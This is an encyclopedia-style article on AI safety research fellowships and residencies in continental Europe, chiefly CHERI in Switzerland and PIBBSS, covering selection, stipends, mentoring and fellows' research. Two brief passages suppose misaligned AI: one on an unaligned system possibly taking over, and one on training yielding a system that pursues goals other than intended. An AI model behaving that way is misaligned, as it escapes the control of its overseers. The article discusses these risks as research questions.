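# Summer research fellowships and residencies for AI safety in continental Europe

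## What these programmes are and what came before them

A summer research fellowship in AI safety is a paid programme, usually lasting six weeks to three months, in which a newcomer carries out a research project, in most cases with advice from a more experienced researcher. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Many fellowships also accept projects on other global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

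From 2021 a handful of small organisations ran AI safety fellowships and residencies in continental Europe, mostly in Switzerland and the Czech Republic. The main ones were the summer fellowship of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), the fellowship of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which recruited scientists from other fields, and the Prague Fall Season, which brought residencies, workshops and visitors together in the city. CHERI and PIBBSS both moved their summer fellowships to London in 2024. Nearly all the published evidence about these programmes comes from the people who ran them.

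### Fellowships, residencies and taught programmes

A fellow receives a stipend from the organisers for the length of the programme and works on one project more or less full time. In Geneva, CHERI (2023) offered $5,500 for eight weeks, plus free accommodation and help with travel costs. A residency is less structured. Participants live and work in one place for a while, on their own or team projects, with or without mentors. Epistea, the Prague organisation behind the Fall Season, made residencies one part of a "season", several months in which residencies, workshops and visits take place in the same city. It reasoned that people working on the same problems collaborate more easily when many of them are in one place at the same time.

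Courses, bootcamps and summer schools exist to teach. The standard introductory course, AI Safety Fundamentals, takes about five hours a week for eight weeks, with three and a half hours each week spent on reading and the rest on discussion with a facilitator, according to the guide *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?* Bootcamps are short and residential. ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day bootcamps, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. Summer schools are shorter still and consist largely of lectures and workshops. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2026) in Prague lasts four days and assumes that attendees already understand current machine learning. None of these formats requires participants to produce research, which is the main purpose of a fellowship.

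### How a programme runs

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, ran a six-week fellowship in the summer of 2020. Its organisers, Rose Hadshar and Eliana Lorch, published an unusually detailed review of it. FHI accepted applications from 19 February to 22 March. Applicants sent a CV and a research proposal, but FHI used the proposal only to assess them, and fellows could later work on something else. About 300 people applied. The organisers interviewed around 50 of them in late April, made offers in early May and started the programme with 27 fellows on 13 July. The fellows ranged from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers.

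Later programmes kept this sequence but changed the tests. In 2023, CHERI's applicants spent an hour to an hour and a half on a few short tasks, and the stronger applicants had a 20-minute interview. The organisers planned to send decisions twelve days after the deadline. CHERI became Pivotal Research in 2024 and has since added more stages. According to Pivotal (2026), shortlisted candidates record a video interview, complete a work task for a particular mentor and then have a personal interview. Pivotal accepts about 3% of applicants, compared with 9% at FHI in 2020.

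A mentor is an experienced researcher who advises a fellow's project. Organisers differ on whether to find the mentor before or after they choose the fellow. The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which ran a fellowship in Cambridge in 2023, accepted fellows first, then helped them sharpen their proposals and look for a mentor. Some of its fellows thought the process of approaching mentors should have been more professional. Pivotal's applicants instead browse a list of mentors and apply to work with specific ones. Its organisers say that a strong match with a specific mentor can often matter more than a candidate's overall background. Choosing the mentor first also avoids the risk of admitting someone whom nobody can supervise.

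Most of FHI's mentors met their fellows once a week for 30 to 60 minutes. Many programmes also have a research manager, a staff member who helps fellows plan, keep to schedule and find contacts without directing the research. ERA's managers met each fellow for an hour a week and spent another half hour preparing. Including comments on drafts, career talks and chats over coffee, they spent between one and a half and four and a half hours per fellow each week. They also questioned fellows' timetables, for example when a fellow expected to write a section in only a day.

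FHI asked its fellows to rate each part of the programme on a scale from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable). Mentoring scored 1.73 and personal introductions to FHI researchers 1.67. A series of about 14 talks, which took considerable effort to organise, scored 1.08, and a default online office scored 0.06. Hadshar and Lorch admitted that they had not thought about how to draw out negative feedback, so the scores are probably too high, and their ranking is more informative than the scores themselves.

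In the final week, 23 of the 27 fellows gave a ten-minute presentation. Fellows usually write a paper, a policy brief or a blog post, which is often unfinished on the last day. FHI's list of outputs, for example, was mostly drafts, plus a paper on vaccine development then under review at a journal. Pivotal now offers up to six months of further funding, mentorship and workspace for strong projects, and accepted about 90% of the requests in its most recent cohort.

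What fellows do next varies. One of FHI's fellows got a paid research position with their mentor, and another won two grants to continue. Two turned away from research careers, which the organisers listed among the benefits. The essay *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* likens fellowships to internships, since a mentor may hire a fellow who does well. Across the field, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) collected figures suggesting that about 80% of alumni go on to work in AI safety, but said the share was probably lower for short or remote programmes.

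### Research output and recruitment

Organisers want fellowships to produce both useful research and more researchers. FHI's *Summer Research Fellowship* page told applicants to expect to produce a research article or something similar. In their review, however, Hadshar and Lorch said the main goal was to help young people do more for the long-term future than they otherwise would have. They expected most of the value to come from changed career plans, new contacts and new skills rather than from finished research.

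The same activities often serve both aims, but the aims favour different programme lengths. Hadshar and Lorch thought six weeks a little too short for a research project, since fellows also need time to settle in, but long enough for much of the career benefit. The programme's predecessor was a summer fellowship run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organisation that supports the movement for using evidence to do as much good as possible. Its fellows also said in 2018 that six weeks was too short. CEA extended the fellowship to eight weeks in 2019, and fellows again said it was too short, though the organisers doubted that two more weeks would have added much. An organiser who wants papers has reason to run a longer programme, but one who wants recruits may do better to spend the money on more people. FHI's own survey was inconclusive. Fellows credited each of the six weeks with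 between 14% and 17% of the value they had gained, so the last week seemed worth about as much to them as the first.

Having two aims can also leave fellows unsure what counts as doing well. Two FHI fellows said that open-ended commitments and unclear paths to success had contributed to their mental health difficulties. The organisers advised their successors to explain before the programme starts that several different outcomes count as success.

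The choice of projects raises the same conflict. ERA aimed to improve the researchers, so it favoured no research agenda and gave little thought to how fellows' projects fitted together. A programme aimed at research output would be more likely to give fellows parts of their mentors' work. This happened once at FHI, where a fellow took on a project that the mentor would otherwise have wanted to do. The organisers estimated that the fellow's time on it was worth slightly less than the same amount of the mentor's time.

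### The mentor bottleneck

The mentor bottleneck is the shortage of experienced AI safety researchers who are willing and able to supervise newcomers. It limits programme size because each fellow needs regular time from a particular mentor, preferably one who knows the topic. Organisers with enough money can rent more desks and pay more stipends within months, but it takes years to train an experienced researcher.

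FHI's 18 volunteer mentors spent roughly 170 hours in total on 24 fellows, or only about seven hours per fellow. At that ratio, though, doubling the cohort would require another 18 mentors. FHI's organisers had less trouble finding mentors than they expected. Without a systematic search, they contacted at least ten more people who they thought would have agreed if there had been a fellow with the right topic. But their mentors worked at FHI itself and five other organisations, all in England or California. A new organisation in Geneva or Prague had few such people nearby.

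Organisers have found ways to manage with few mentors. Some accept mentors from neighbouring subjects. Eight of FHI's fellows wished for more subject expertise, yet seven of them mostly gave their own mentor full marks when asked whether that person should mentor others. Other organisers let research managers take over planning and encouragement, or supervise fellows in groups. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* describes fellowships in which each mentor has three or four fellows and one manager looks after five such groups. But research managers are also in short supply, according to Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a large fellowship for AI safety researchers.

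In the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021*, Adam Gleave wrote that mentorship might soon stop being a major bottleneck, since more senior safety researchers were graduating and growth in the number of doctoral candidates seemed to be slowing. Five years later, the shortage persists on a larger scale. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete technical fellowships in 2026, and reports that senior researchers who could guide them are hard to find. Many fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of mentors is not the only limit.

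### Before 2021

AI Safety Camp was the first attempt on the continent to get round the bottleneck. Volunteers started it after Linda Linsefors went to a conference in London in November 2017 looking for people to do research with. The original proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, presented it as a way to try out research without committing the time that a doctorate or master's degree takes. Participants formed small teams, prepared online for six or seven weeks and then worked together in person for about ten days. The camp had no teachers, and one stated goal was to make efficient use of the few experts available.

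Linsefors reported after the first camp that experts were still hard to get, as many senior researchers were slow to answer requests for advice. If the organisers waited until the teams had chosen topics, answers might come too late, but writing earlier would mean approaching people with the wrong specialism. In the end the teams had to contact advisers themselves.

AI Safety Camp's own records list four in-person editions in Europe, if one counts Gran Canaria, a Spanish island off the coast of Africa.

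| Dates | Place | Applicants | Took part | Teams | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–22 April 2018 | Las Palmas, Gran Canaria | 31 | 20 | 5 | €579 |
| 4–14 October 2018 | Louti, near Prague | 57 | 27 | 10 | €547 |
| 26 April–5 May 2019 | Madrid | 69 | 28 | 9 | €750 |
| 9–18 October 2022 | Louti, near Prague | by invitation | 11 | – | about $2,000 |

Linsefors gave slightly different numbers for the first camp, with 32 applications and 25 acceptances. Within a month of that camp, one team had funding to continue and at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety. An experienced researcher judged the Madrid camp "on the edge of fundable", and the organisers thought it was probably their least well-organised. They planned the next camp for Toronto, but the pandemic forced it online in May 2020. Apart from the small 2022 gathering, the camp has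 been online since. In 2022 the organisers did not pay the stipends they had promised, because of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed many projects in the field.

The Czech Association for Effective Altruism organised the first Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague in August 2018, the same year as the city's first camp. One attendee recalled, in the write-up *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, about 15 hours of talks on subjects such as how a machine might infer human values from behaviour and how to measure an AI system's side effects. The school and the camp shared many organisers and participants. According to a comment on the write-up, the school offered talks, coffee breaks and a structured programme with little time for independent research, while the camp offered the reverse. The commenter thought that some mixture might be worth trying one day,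 and the later fellowships came close to this by combining talks, mentors and weeks of independent work. The school held its fourth edition in July 2024.

In Britain, FHI's programme replaced the CEA fellowship, which had admitted 11 of about 90 applicants in 2019 and which CEA no longer wanted to run. The 2020 edition was remote because of the pandemic, so the organisers could take more than twice as many people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship* also began in 2020 and has run every year since. The Center prefers fellows who can work from its London office.

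A few funders recur throughout this history. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations, and a small team of managers chooses the grants. It gave away $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, including $85,000 for AI Safety Camp. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $675,000 of it went to the LTFF in 2021. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a much larger grantmaker. It employed Asya Bergal while she chaired the LTFF, so the funders were not wholly independent of one another.

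FHI did not run its fellowship in 2021. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) noted this in *July 2021*, their report on the LTFF's grants, and Bergal thought it plausible that too few summer places remained for students who might become very strong researchers. Other programmes had already run out of room and were referring applicants to CHERI, then in its first year. The LTFF paid for four of those applicants to attend.

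## The Swiss summer fellowship, 2021 to 2023

The Swiss fellowship started as a six-week summer research programme on global catastrophic risks, which Naomi Nederlof of Effective Altruism Geneva was to run for students in Switzerland. The LTFF paid out $34,064 for it in April 2021. By July the programme belonged to the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), a new project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. CH is Switzerland's country code, and the other letters stand for "existential risk initiative", a name shared with groups at Stanford (SERI) and Cambridge (CERI). According to the EA Forum entry *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative*, CHERI wanted to get students, researchers and professors working on global catastrophic risks by offering them skills, knowledge and a network.

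### 2021: a trial with two small grants

Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, explained the first grant in the fund's report. He wrote that EA Geneva had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a priority. Most of them then left the city, largely because the organisations working on such questions were elsewhere. The group had run events before without notable problems, and Gooen thought it could easily manage ten students. He thought FHI's 2020 programme had been good but too small, and since FHI was not repeating it, a new programme seemed more useful. If the Geneva programme went well, groups in other cities could copy it.

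Gooen had several doubts. Nobody had run this programme before, and planning was at an early stage. Some advisers, mainly mentors, had agreed to help, but Nederlof needed more, and Gooen used the grant report to ask for volunteers. He was even less sure about the students, because SERI and other centres took applicants from all over the world, and the best students at Swiss universities might go there instead. He also did not expect much from the research itself. Summer projects like these often did not seem directly useful to him, though they could hint at more useful work later.

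CHERI at first invited applications from students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad, including anyone starting or finishing a degree that year. It appears to have soon opened the programme to people elsewhere in Europe, including Britain. Gooen's impression was that more people worldwide wanted a summer place that year than anyone had expected.

CHERI had told the four applicants referred by other programmes, which were full, that it could take them but might not be able to pay them. The LTFF then gave another $11,094. Asya Bergal wrote in her report with colleagues that she was unsure how good such a new programme would be, but thought some students would benefit simply from a somewhat structured setting for research. She also worried that relations within the group could suffer if some students worked without pay.

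The two grants imply the following costs if CHERI filled all ten original places and the four extra students also stayed six weeks.

| | First grant | Second grant | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $34,064 | $11,094 | $45,158 |
| Students | up to 10 | 4 | up to 14 |
| What it covered | running the programme, including help with stipends | stipends, work hours and retreat costs | – |
| Per student | $3,406 | $2,774 | $3,226 |
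| Per student per week | $568 | $462 | $538 |

The extra students cost the fund about a fifth less each, perhaps because the first grant had already covered some fixed costs. The true cost per student may have been higher than either figure. Gooen wrote only that his grant would help with stipends, and no public budget shows what else CHERI spent or whether it paid mentors. With only eight students, the first grant would have come to $4,258 each. Both grants were small for the fund. The first made up about 2% of the money in its round, in which SERI received $60,000.

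Despite Gooen's doubts about a first attempt, CHERI ran the programme in 2021 and again in each of the next two summers. CHERI also found mentors. One 2021 fellow, Eleos Arete Citrini, had weekly video calls with François Jaquet, whom CHERI had assigned to the project. Citrini's topic was mostly moral philosophy, so CHERI did not need one of the few experienced technical safety researchers to supervise it. There is no public list of the other mentors, so it is unclear whether every fellow had similar help.

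The doubt about whether Switzerland had enough strong students is harder to settle. Gooen had worried that larger programmes would take the best applicants, but in 2021 those programmes had more good applicants than places and sent some to CHERI. This made the programme easier to fill, but because CHERI widened its search, nobody found out whether a purely Swiss programme would have worked. The final number of fellows and the share from Swiss universities are not public.

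### 2022: a longer programme, mostly online

The second fellowship lasted eight weeks, from 4 July to 28 August 2022, and had 21 fellows. They worked mostly remotely, but CHERI brought them together for the first week (4 to 8 July) and a closing weekend (26 to 28 August). It also planned two optional coworking sessions, and a few fellows arranged to stay in the same place. There is no public record of where the group met. These details come from the organisers' plans at the start of the summer, so some may have changed.

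Each fellow received 6,000 Swiss francs, then about $6,000, plus travel and accommodation for the meetings. CHERI had planned to pay much less but raised the stipend to match SERI and CERI, which ran similar fellowships that summer. At $750 a week, the stipend alone was higher than the LTFF's whole contribution per student in 2021. Stipends for 21 fellows would have totaled about $126,000, nearly three times the two LTFF grants combined.

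Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to CHERI's summer fellowship, worth $286,500 in total. It gives no dates for them, so outsiders can't tell how much went to each summer. They probably paid for much of 2022 and 2023, since the LTFF's known grants to CHERI were both for 2021. The four known grants total $331,658.

CHERI received far fewer applications than the other two programmes and accepted a larger share.

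| Programme, 2022 | Weeks | Applicants | Fellows | Accepted | Stipend per week | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI, Switzerland | 8 | about 80 | 21 | 26% | $750 | mostly online, with a week and a weekend together |
| SERI, Stanford | 10 | about 325 | 33 | 10% | $750 | 12 in person, 21 remote |
| CERI, Cambridge | 10 | about 650 | 24 | 4% | $706 | in person, with shared accommodation |

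Applicants to CHERI first sent either a one-page project proposal or five possible research questions, so someone without a project in mind could still get in. Those who reached the second round had an interview and completed a survey about the quality of their reasoning, which included a short essay.

The high acceptance rate partly reflects a small applicant pool, which gives some support to Gooen's worry about recruiting in Switzerland. But Naomi Nederlof explained that CHERI also chose some fellows because they were less familiar with existential risk and effective altruism. It found most of these applicants through Swiss university newsletters. Nederlof described them as possible "high-risk/high-reward" choices. A newcomer might lose interest, but admitting one who stayed could make more difference than admitting someone already committed to the field, who might well have found a similar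 place elsewhere.

The three programmes surveyed their fellows that summer, asking them to estimate the probability that they would spend at least five years in work closely related to reducing existential risk. The average across the programmes was about 80% at the start and did not measurably rise. CHERI's fellows gave estimates about one standard deviation lower than the others, and their estimates changed more. Four of them lowered their estimates substantially, but the largest increase in any of the programmes also came from a CHERI fellow.

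One would expect large movements in both directions from people whose plans were still open. They do not show that CHERI had a better effect on average. The data are also thin, since only 25 people across all three programmes gave final answers that could be matched to their first ones. A fall in someone's estimate is not necessarily a failure, because it is useful to learn early that a career does not suit you.

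The CHERI team found mentors through its own contacts and tried to match them to the fellows' preferences. Fellows in all three programmes generally found their mentors friendly and useful. CHERI's mentors scored slightly lower on both counts, though scores varied widely between fellows. The small team in Switzerland had fewer specialists to call on than its counterparts at Stanford and Cambridge, which could explain the difference, but so could chance, since few people answered. There is no public list of the 2022 mentors.

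CHERI also used the summer to test whether a week and a weekend together would give fellows most of the benefits of a fully in-person programme. The results were moderately encouraging, and meeting for only part of the programme looked like good value for an organiser with little money. Fellows who did this felt about as much a part of the group as those who attended entirely in person. Both groups expected to stay in touch with about five other fellows, compared with two for fully remote fellows, and felt able to ask about ten people for career help, compared with four.

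However, CERI's fellows, who were together throughout, rated their enjoyment about one point higher out of ten than fellows of the other two programmes did. Three CHERI fellows estimated that they had lost between 30 and 100 hours to organisational problems. The upper figure is equivalent to two and a half weeks of full-time work in an eight-week programme. All three still seemed to enjoy the programme, and they may have misread the question, which was ambiguous.

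### 2023: eight weeks in Geneva

In 2023 CHERI brought everyone to Geneva for the whole programme, from 3 July to 27 August. Tobias Häberli announced the fellowship on 27 March. CHERI (2023) particularly wanted fellows interested in the governance of global catastrophic risks, because it had close connections with policy organisations working on it, but it also expected to take several people with more technical projects. Fellows would share an office at a policy hub and have access to the United Nations library. Gooen had noted in 2021 that Geneva was one of the UN's two main centres, and the 2023 programme was the first to build its recruitment around this.

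The LTFF had first funded the scheme for students in Switzerland, but by now CHERI no longer required a link to a Swiss university and was bringing in students from abroad. Students of any subject could apply, from bachelor's level to doctorate, as could people about to start a degree and those who had graduated within the past year. Applicants had to be free to work full time in Geneva for all of July and August, and CHERI offered to help with visas.

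Applicants had just under three weeks, until 16 April, to complete a set of short tasks taking 60 to 90 minutes in total. The 20-minute interviews followed in the week of 24 April, and CHERI planned to make its final decisions by 28 April. It would try to decide sooner for anyone who needed it.

The $5,500 stipend was about $688 a week, slightly less than in 2022, but CHERI now housed its fellows for all eight weeks. Because Geneva is expensive, the housing probably made the 2023 offer more generous overall and more costly per fellow. CHERI has not published the total cost or the number of applicants and fellows.

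CHERI promised fellows mentoring from experienced researchers, and talks and workshops by researchers from around Europe. It did not name the mentors or explain how it would match them with fellows. Meeting in Geneva probably made little difference to who could mentor, since video calls let CHERI look for supervisors outside Switzerland. Asked about its move to London, the organisation, by then called Pivotal Research (2024), said that access to mentors was not a major concern because most conversations with them would be online wherever the fellows were. Citrini had already worked with a mentor online in 2021.

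### What the fellows wrote

Citrini's project is the best documented piece of AI research from the Swiss years. Citrini published a summary in September 2021 as *The Metaethics and Normative Ethics of AGI Value Alignment*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can solve problems across roughly as many fields as a person can, and value alignment is the attempt to make such a system share human values. Metaethics is the study of what morality is, including whether there are moral truths at all. Citrini argued that much of value alignment depends on metaethical questions, on what different answers to them would imply, and on how AI developers deal with their uncertainty about the answers.

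One of these questions is whether a very intelligent system would work out what is right and then do it. According to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring better goals. Citrini argued that rejecting the thesis would be extremely risky. To do so safely, a developer would have to be very confident that every agent who recognises a moral truth feels moved to act on it, and Citrini thought nobody should be that confident. An AGI might reason well about ethics and still be indifferent to its own conclusions, so its developers would have to make it good at moral behaviour as well as moral reasoning.

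Citrini was less certain whether an AGI could be a moral agent, capable of acting rightly or wrongly. Moral agency seems to require moral deliberation, and serious deliberation may require sentience, the capacity to have feelings. If machines never become sentient, they might never be moral agents in more than a minimal sense. Each step is only a possibility, so Citrini warned against concluding that artificial moral agency is impossible.

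The most practical part concerns "value lock-in", a process that makes it much harder to change the values of the agents who shape the world. If developers permanently built their own values, or even an average of everyone's, into the first AGI, later generations might be unable to correct a mistake. Citrini also rejected deliberately leaving an AGI unaligned in order to stay open-minded about values, because a sufficiently intelligent system might take over and not be open-minded itself. Citrini thought it better to fix only as many values as are needed to prevent a catastrophe, and favoured systems that remain uncertain about values, can revise them, and aim at something like an idealised version of what people want.

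These arguments are reasons for caution, but they are far from a method for building such a system. Citrini presented the work as a research agenda, with two appendices of further questions, and said it did not contain lengthy arguments for definite answers. Citrini also made a more specific suggestion, that current approaches to alignment seemed to fit consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, better than ethical theories based on duties or character. Citrini thought this was a comparatively concrete problem that researchers could make progress on.

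Citrini began with only a few dozen hours of background in metaethics and about the same in AGI. He found Jaquet's weekly calls and comments very valuable. The result is close to what Gooen had predicted. It is more useful as a list of questions for later work than as a finding, but is a substantial piece of writing for a newcomer after one summer.

Other work connected with CHERI ranged well beyond AI. The EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* lists eight research posts by six authors from 2021 to 2023, and only Citrini's has AI in its title. Being listed there connects a post with CHERI but does not prove that its author wrote it during the fellowship.

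Three of the other posts date from August and September 2021. Rémi T asked how economists could best contribute to preventing and preparing for pandemics, and in a shorter piece proposed visualising catastrophic risks with rectangles. Benedikt Schmidt used a model to study how ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones, bears on efforts to reduce existential risk. In November 2022 the forum member taoburga published a long list of ways to improve how institutions make decisions.

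Space was a recurring subject in 2023. Yannick Muehlhaeuser wrote about the risks of governing space badly, and a week later about the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would settle important moral questions before doing anything irreversible. It addresses the same danger as Citrini's discussion of lock-in. Both posts appeared in July, within the first four weeks of the fellowship, so Muehlhaeuser may have done much of the work before it began. In November, Christopher Lankhof published a detailed appraisal of space settlement and its relation to existential risk.

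Six authors is few compared with the 21 fellows in 2022 alone. Some fellows may have published elsewhere, and others may have left with an unfinished draft, as many did at FHI. There is no public list of all the projects or public follow-up on what the fellows did in later years. The report on the 2022 survey of fellows got the highest score from forum readers in the listing, 102 points. The highest-scoring research post, a list of ways to improve institutional decisions, got 92, and Citrini's got 25.

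## A fellowship for scientists from other fields: PIBBSS in summer 2022

In the summer of 2022, while CHERI was running its second fellowship, it was also a partner in a new one called PIBBSS. PIBBSS recruited people who could already do research in neuroscience, biology, physics, philosophy, economics or a similar subject, and paired them with AI alignment researchers. Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ organised the programme with a small team. According to the call for applications, *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, the other partners were SERI at Stanford and the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague.

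### Why look beyond computer science?

Much alignment research concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers cannot test their ideas on them. But they can study things that already behave in complex or intelligent ways, such as brains, ecosystems, languages and political institutions. These adapt, learn and recover from disturbances, and advanced AI systems may do so for similar reasons. One early supporter compared this approach to the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum's reasoning about aliens. Kershenbaum cannot observe aliens, but he can study how natural selection constrains animals on Earth. He expects those constraints to reveal more about how aliens behave than about what they look like.

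Alignment researchers had borrowed from other sciences before. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors had compared training to natural selection in their work on how trained systems acquire goals of their own. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, yet the humans it produced pursue many other goals. Similarly, a training process might select an AI system for one goal but produce a system that pursues another.

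To make a useful comparison between two fields, someone has to know both in detail, find a concept that matters in both, check that the comparison holds and work out where it breaks down. Few alignment researchers have time to master a second science, though Steve Byrnes learned neuroscience for his research. Most scientists in other fields knew little about alignment and had no professional reason to work on it. PIBBSS offered to pay them to try it for a summer with an alignment researcher, who would supply the knowledge of alignment they lacked.

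One sample project, based on a suggestion by Jan Kulveit, would use ecology to study what kinds of AI might develop. Ecosystems with plenty of energy, such as rainforests, tend to have many species, a large number of which get their energy in fairly simple ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, and some of them are more flexible and intelligent in how they find food. Alignment researchers disagree about whether the future will bring a few general AI agents or many specialised services. The project would first check whether the ecological pattern also holds in deserts, mountains and seas, then examine whether existing models of it help explain how money and computing power might favour one kind of AI over the other.

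The rainforest project also shows the risk of such comparisons, since computing power may not affect AI systems as sunlight affects a forest. The organisers knew that many comparisons might be shallow and that it would be hard to tell which in advance. They hoped that the fellow would notice mistakes about ecology and the mentor mistakes about AI. They expected most attempts to lead nowhere, but thought that a few productive lines of research would make up for the rest.

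### The grant and its terms

The Long-Term Future Fund gave $305,000 for the PIBBSS fellowship in the second half of 2021, through Effective Altruism Switzerland, CHERI's parent organisation. This was about a seventh of the money in that round and nearly seven times what the fund had paid towards CHERI's first summer. Hubinger, who evaluated the application, explained in *December 2021*, the grant report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, that the fund approved the grant mainly because so many strong mentors were keen to take part. New programmes usually lacked such mentors.

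Hubinger's main worry was that the fellows might not continue with good AI safety work once the programme ended, since PIBBSS was deliberately looking for people without much background in AI safety or effective altruism. He decided it was worth the risk because the field badly needed people with other kinds of training, and because the fund would at least learn how many fellows stayed in the field.

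Each fellow received $3,000 a month. For 20 fellows over three months, this comes to $180,000, or 59% of the grant. The remaining $125,000, about $6,250 per fellow, would have had to cover two retreats, travel, help with accommodation and the organisers' own work. PIBBSS may also have used other money, in which case stipends took up a smaller share of the grant.

The stipend works out at $750 a week, the same as at CHERI and SERI that summer. The whole grant was $15,250 per fellow, compared with roughly $3,200 per student for CHERI's first summer. PIBBSS ran for twice as long, but even per week the fund paid more than twice as much. Some of the difference is due to whom PIBBSS recruited, since a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher gives up more to take part than an undergraduate with a free summer.

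### Twelve weeks, mostly apart

PIBBSS received 121 applications. It gave about 60 applicants a work task, interviewed about 40 and ended up with 20 fellows, or 17% of all who applied. That share was lower than at CHERI in the same year but much higher than at CERI in Cambridge.

About five of the fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. There were also two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Six of the 20 had hardly come across AI risk before, ten knew of it but had not followed the technical discussions, and only four had any technical background in the subject.

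Because of this, the programme began with teaching. For six weeks before the official start, the fellows met in a reading group on the basic arguments about AI risk. Then, at the start of the summer, they went to a retreat outside Oxford, where the sessions covered four subjects:

- AI risk, including why systems with very different goals might all seek power or resources
- how to reason about future systems, and how to recognise where a comparison with nature fails
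- some of the mathematics, chiefly information theory and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards
- the main directions of alignment research

The fellowship itself lasted 12 weeks, from mid-June to early September. Fellows could work from anywhere, and PIBBSS helped with the cost of visiting their mentors. They had weekly check-ins, optional group work sessions and a talk roughly every two weeks. Some speakers came from alignment research and others from outside it, such as the biologist Michael Levin, who spoke about agency at different levels of living systems. Fellows could also choose to stay in Prague and use a shared office. A year later, the whole cohort spent six weeks together at Fixed Point, a shared house and office in the city.

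The second retreat took place near Prague a few weeks before the fellowship ended, next to that year's Human-Aligned AI Summer School. Fellows presented their work and practised "double crux", a method in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. One disagreement was over whether internal representations play a fundamentally different role in human thinking than in the behaviour of single cells.

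### From mentors' interests to projects

Ammann and TJ first asked the mentors which ideas from other disciplines they most wanted to explore. They sorted the answers into a "research map" with six groups: minds and cognition, ways of learning what people want, the production of knowledge, social and economic coordination, evolutionary selection, and the role of information and goals in autonomous behaviour. The mentors then proposed projects, and PIBBSS looked for fellows with the right expertise.

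The organisers reasoned that a busy researcher who volunteers to supervise a project probably thinks it is worth doing. This test of quality takes little effort, but it is not independent, because it favours projects that alignment researchers already find interesting. It could miss an important idea that a scientist from another field knows about but no alignment researcher has thought to ask about.

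Starting with the mentors also gave them a reason to take part. PIBBSS was offering the 14 mentors collaborators who knew things they did not, which is more attractive than students who need teaching. But mentors were harder to replace. If a mentor who wanted to work with an evolutionary biologist dropped out, one interested in economics would be little help to the biologist. PIBBSS still matches people in much the same way. Applicants to its winter fellowship in Cape Town, which runs from November 2026 to February 2027, do not need a project in mind, according to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship*. Staff help match them with mentors and develop projects during the interviews.

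The resulting 18 or so projects fell into six areas. The numbers are the organisers' approximations.

| Area | Fellows | Projects | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 | clarify what agents, goals and optimisation are |
| Complex systems | 4 | 3 | describe how adaptive systems behave at different scales |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 | understand brain-like AI and whether digital minds could matter morally |
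| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 | apply ideas from other sciences to modern machine learning |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | study how AI affects knowledge and society |
| Applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | run experiments and build software |

"Prosaic alignment" means making AI systems safe on the assumption that they will resemble today's machine learning models, without any fundamentally new technique.

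### When is something an agent?

The project with the most public documentation is in agent foundations. Two fellows, Josiah and Daniel, were doctoral students in logic and philosophy of science, and their mentors, Ramana and Abram, were alignment researchers. The four spent several weeks before the summer thinking of possible projects. They then published five of them in *Formal Philosophy and Alignment Possible Projects* and asked other researchers which were most promising.

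One idea was to work out from an agent's behaviour which concepts it thinks in. Theorems in decision theory let an observer infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its choices, but they assume the observer already knows how the agent divides up the world. People may not know this about an AI system.

Another idea was based on the fact that people's preferences are inconsistent and depend on what has happened to them, so there may be no true set of preferences for an AI system to discover. The team suggested treating one person as a group of possible future selves who want different things. The team could then try a method that Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms had developed for comparing how much different people value things. This method relies on convention instead of assuming that there is a correct answer.

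The idea they developed furthest concerned expected utility, the standard account of rational choice. For each option, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the value of every possible outcome by how likely it thinks the outcome is, then adds up the results. It picks the option with the highest total. Many arguments about AI treat advanced systems as maximisers of this kind. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* explains that this description fits almost anything. A rock can count as a perfect maximiser if one assumes that it most wants to sit still, or to roll when something bumps it. Because the description fits rocks as well as people, it does not help anyone predict what an AI system will do.

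The theory has more content when value can be measured in something, such as money. Suppose someone pays a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, then another dollar to swap it back. This person is either irrational, has no consistent preference between the fruits, or doesn't mind losing money. But an unfamiliar system may have no obvious equivalent of money.

The team therefore turned to a definition of optimisation by Alex Flint, another alignment researcher. Flint imagines all the states that a system and its surroundings could be in. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of these states towards a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it stays wherever it is. The more starting points lead to the target, and the less disturbances matter, the more robust the system is. The team hoped to prove that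 an agent that maximises expected utility becomes a more robust optimiser as it gets more options. If so, knowing such an agent's goals would help to predict what will happen in the world.

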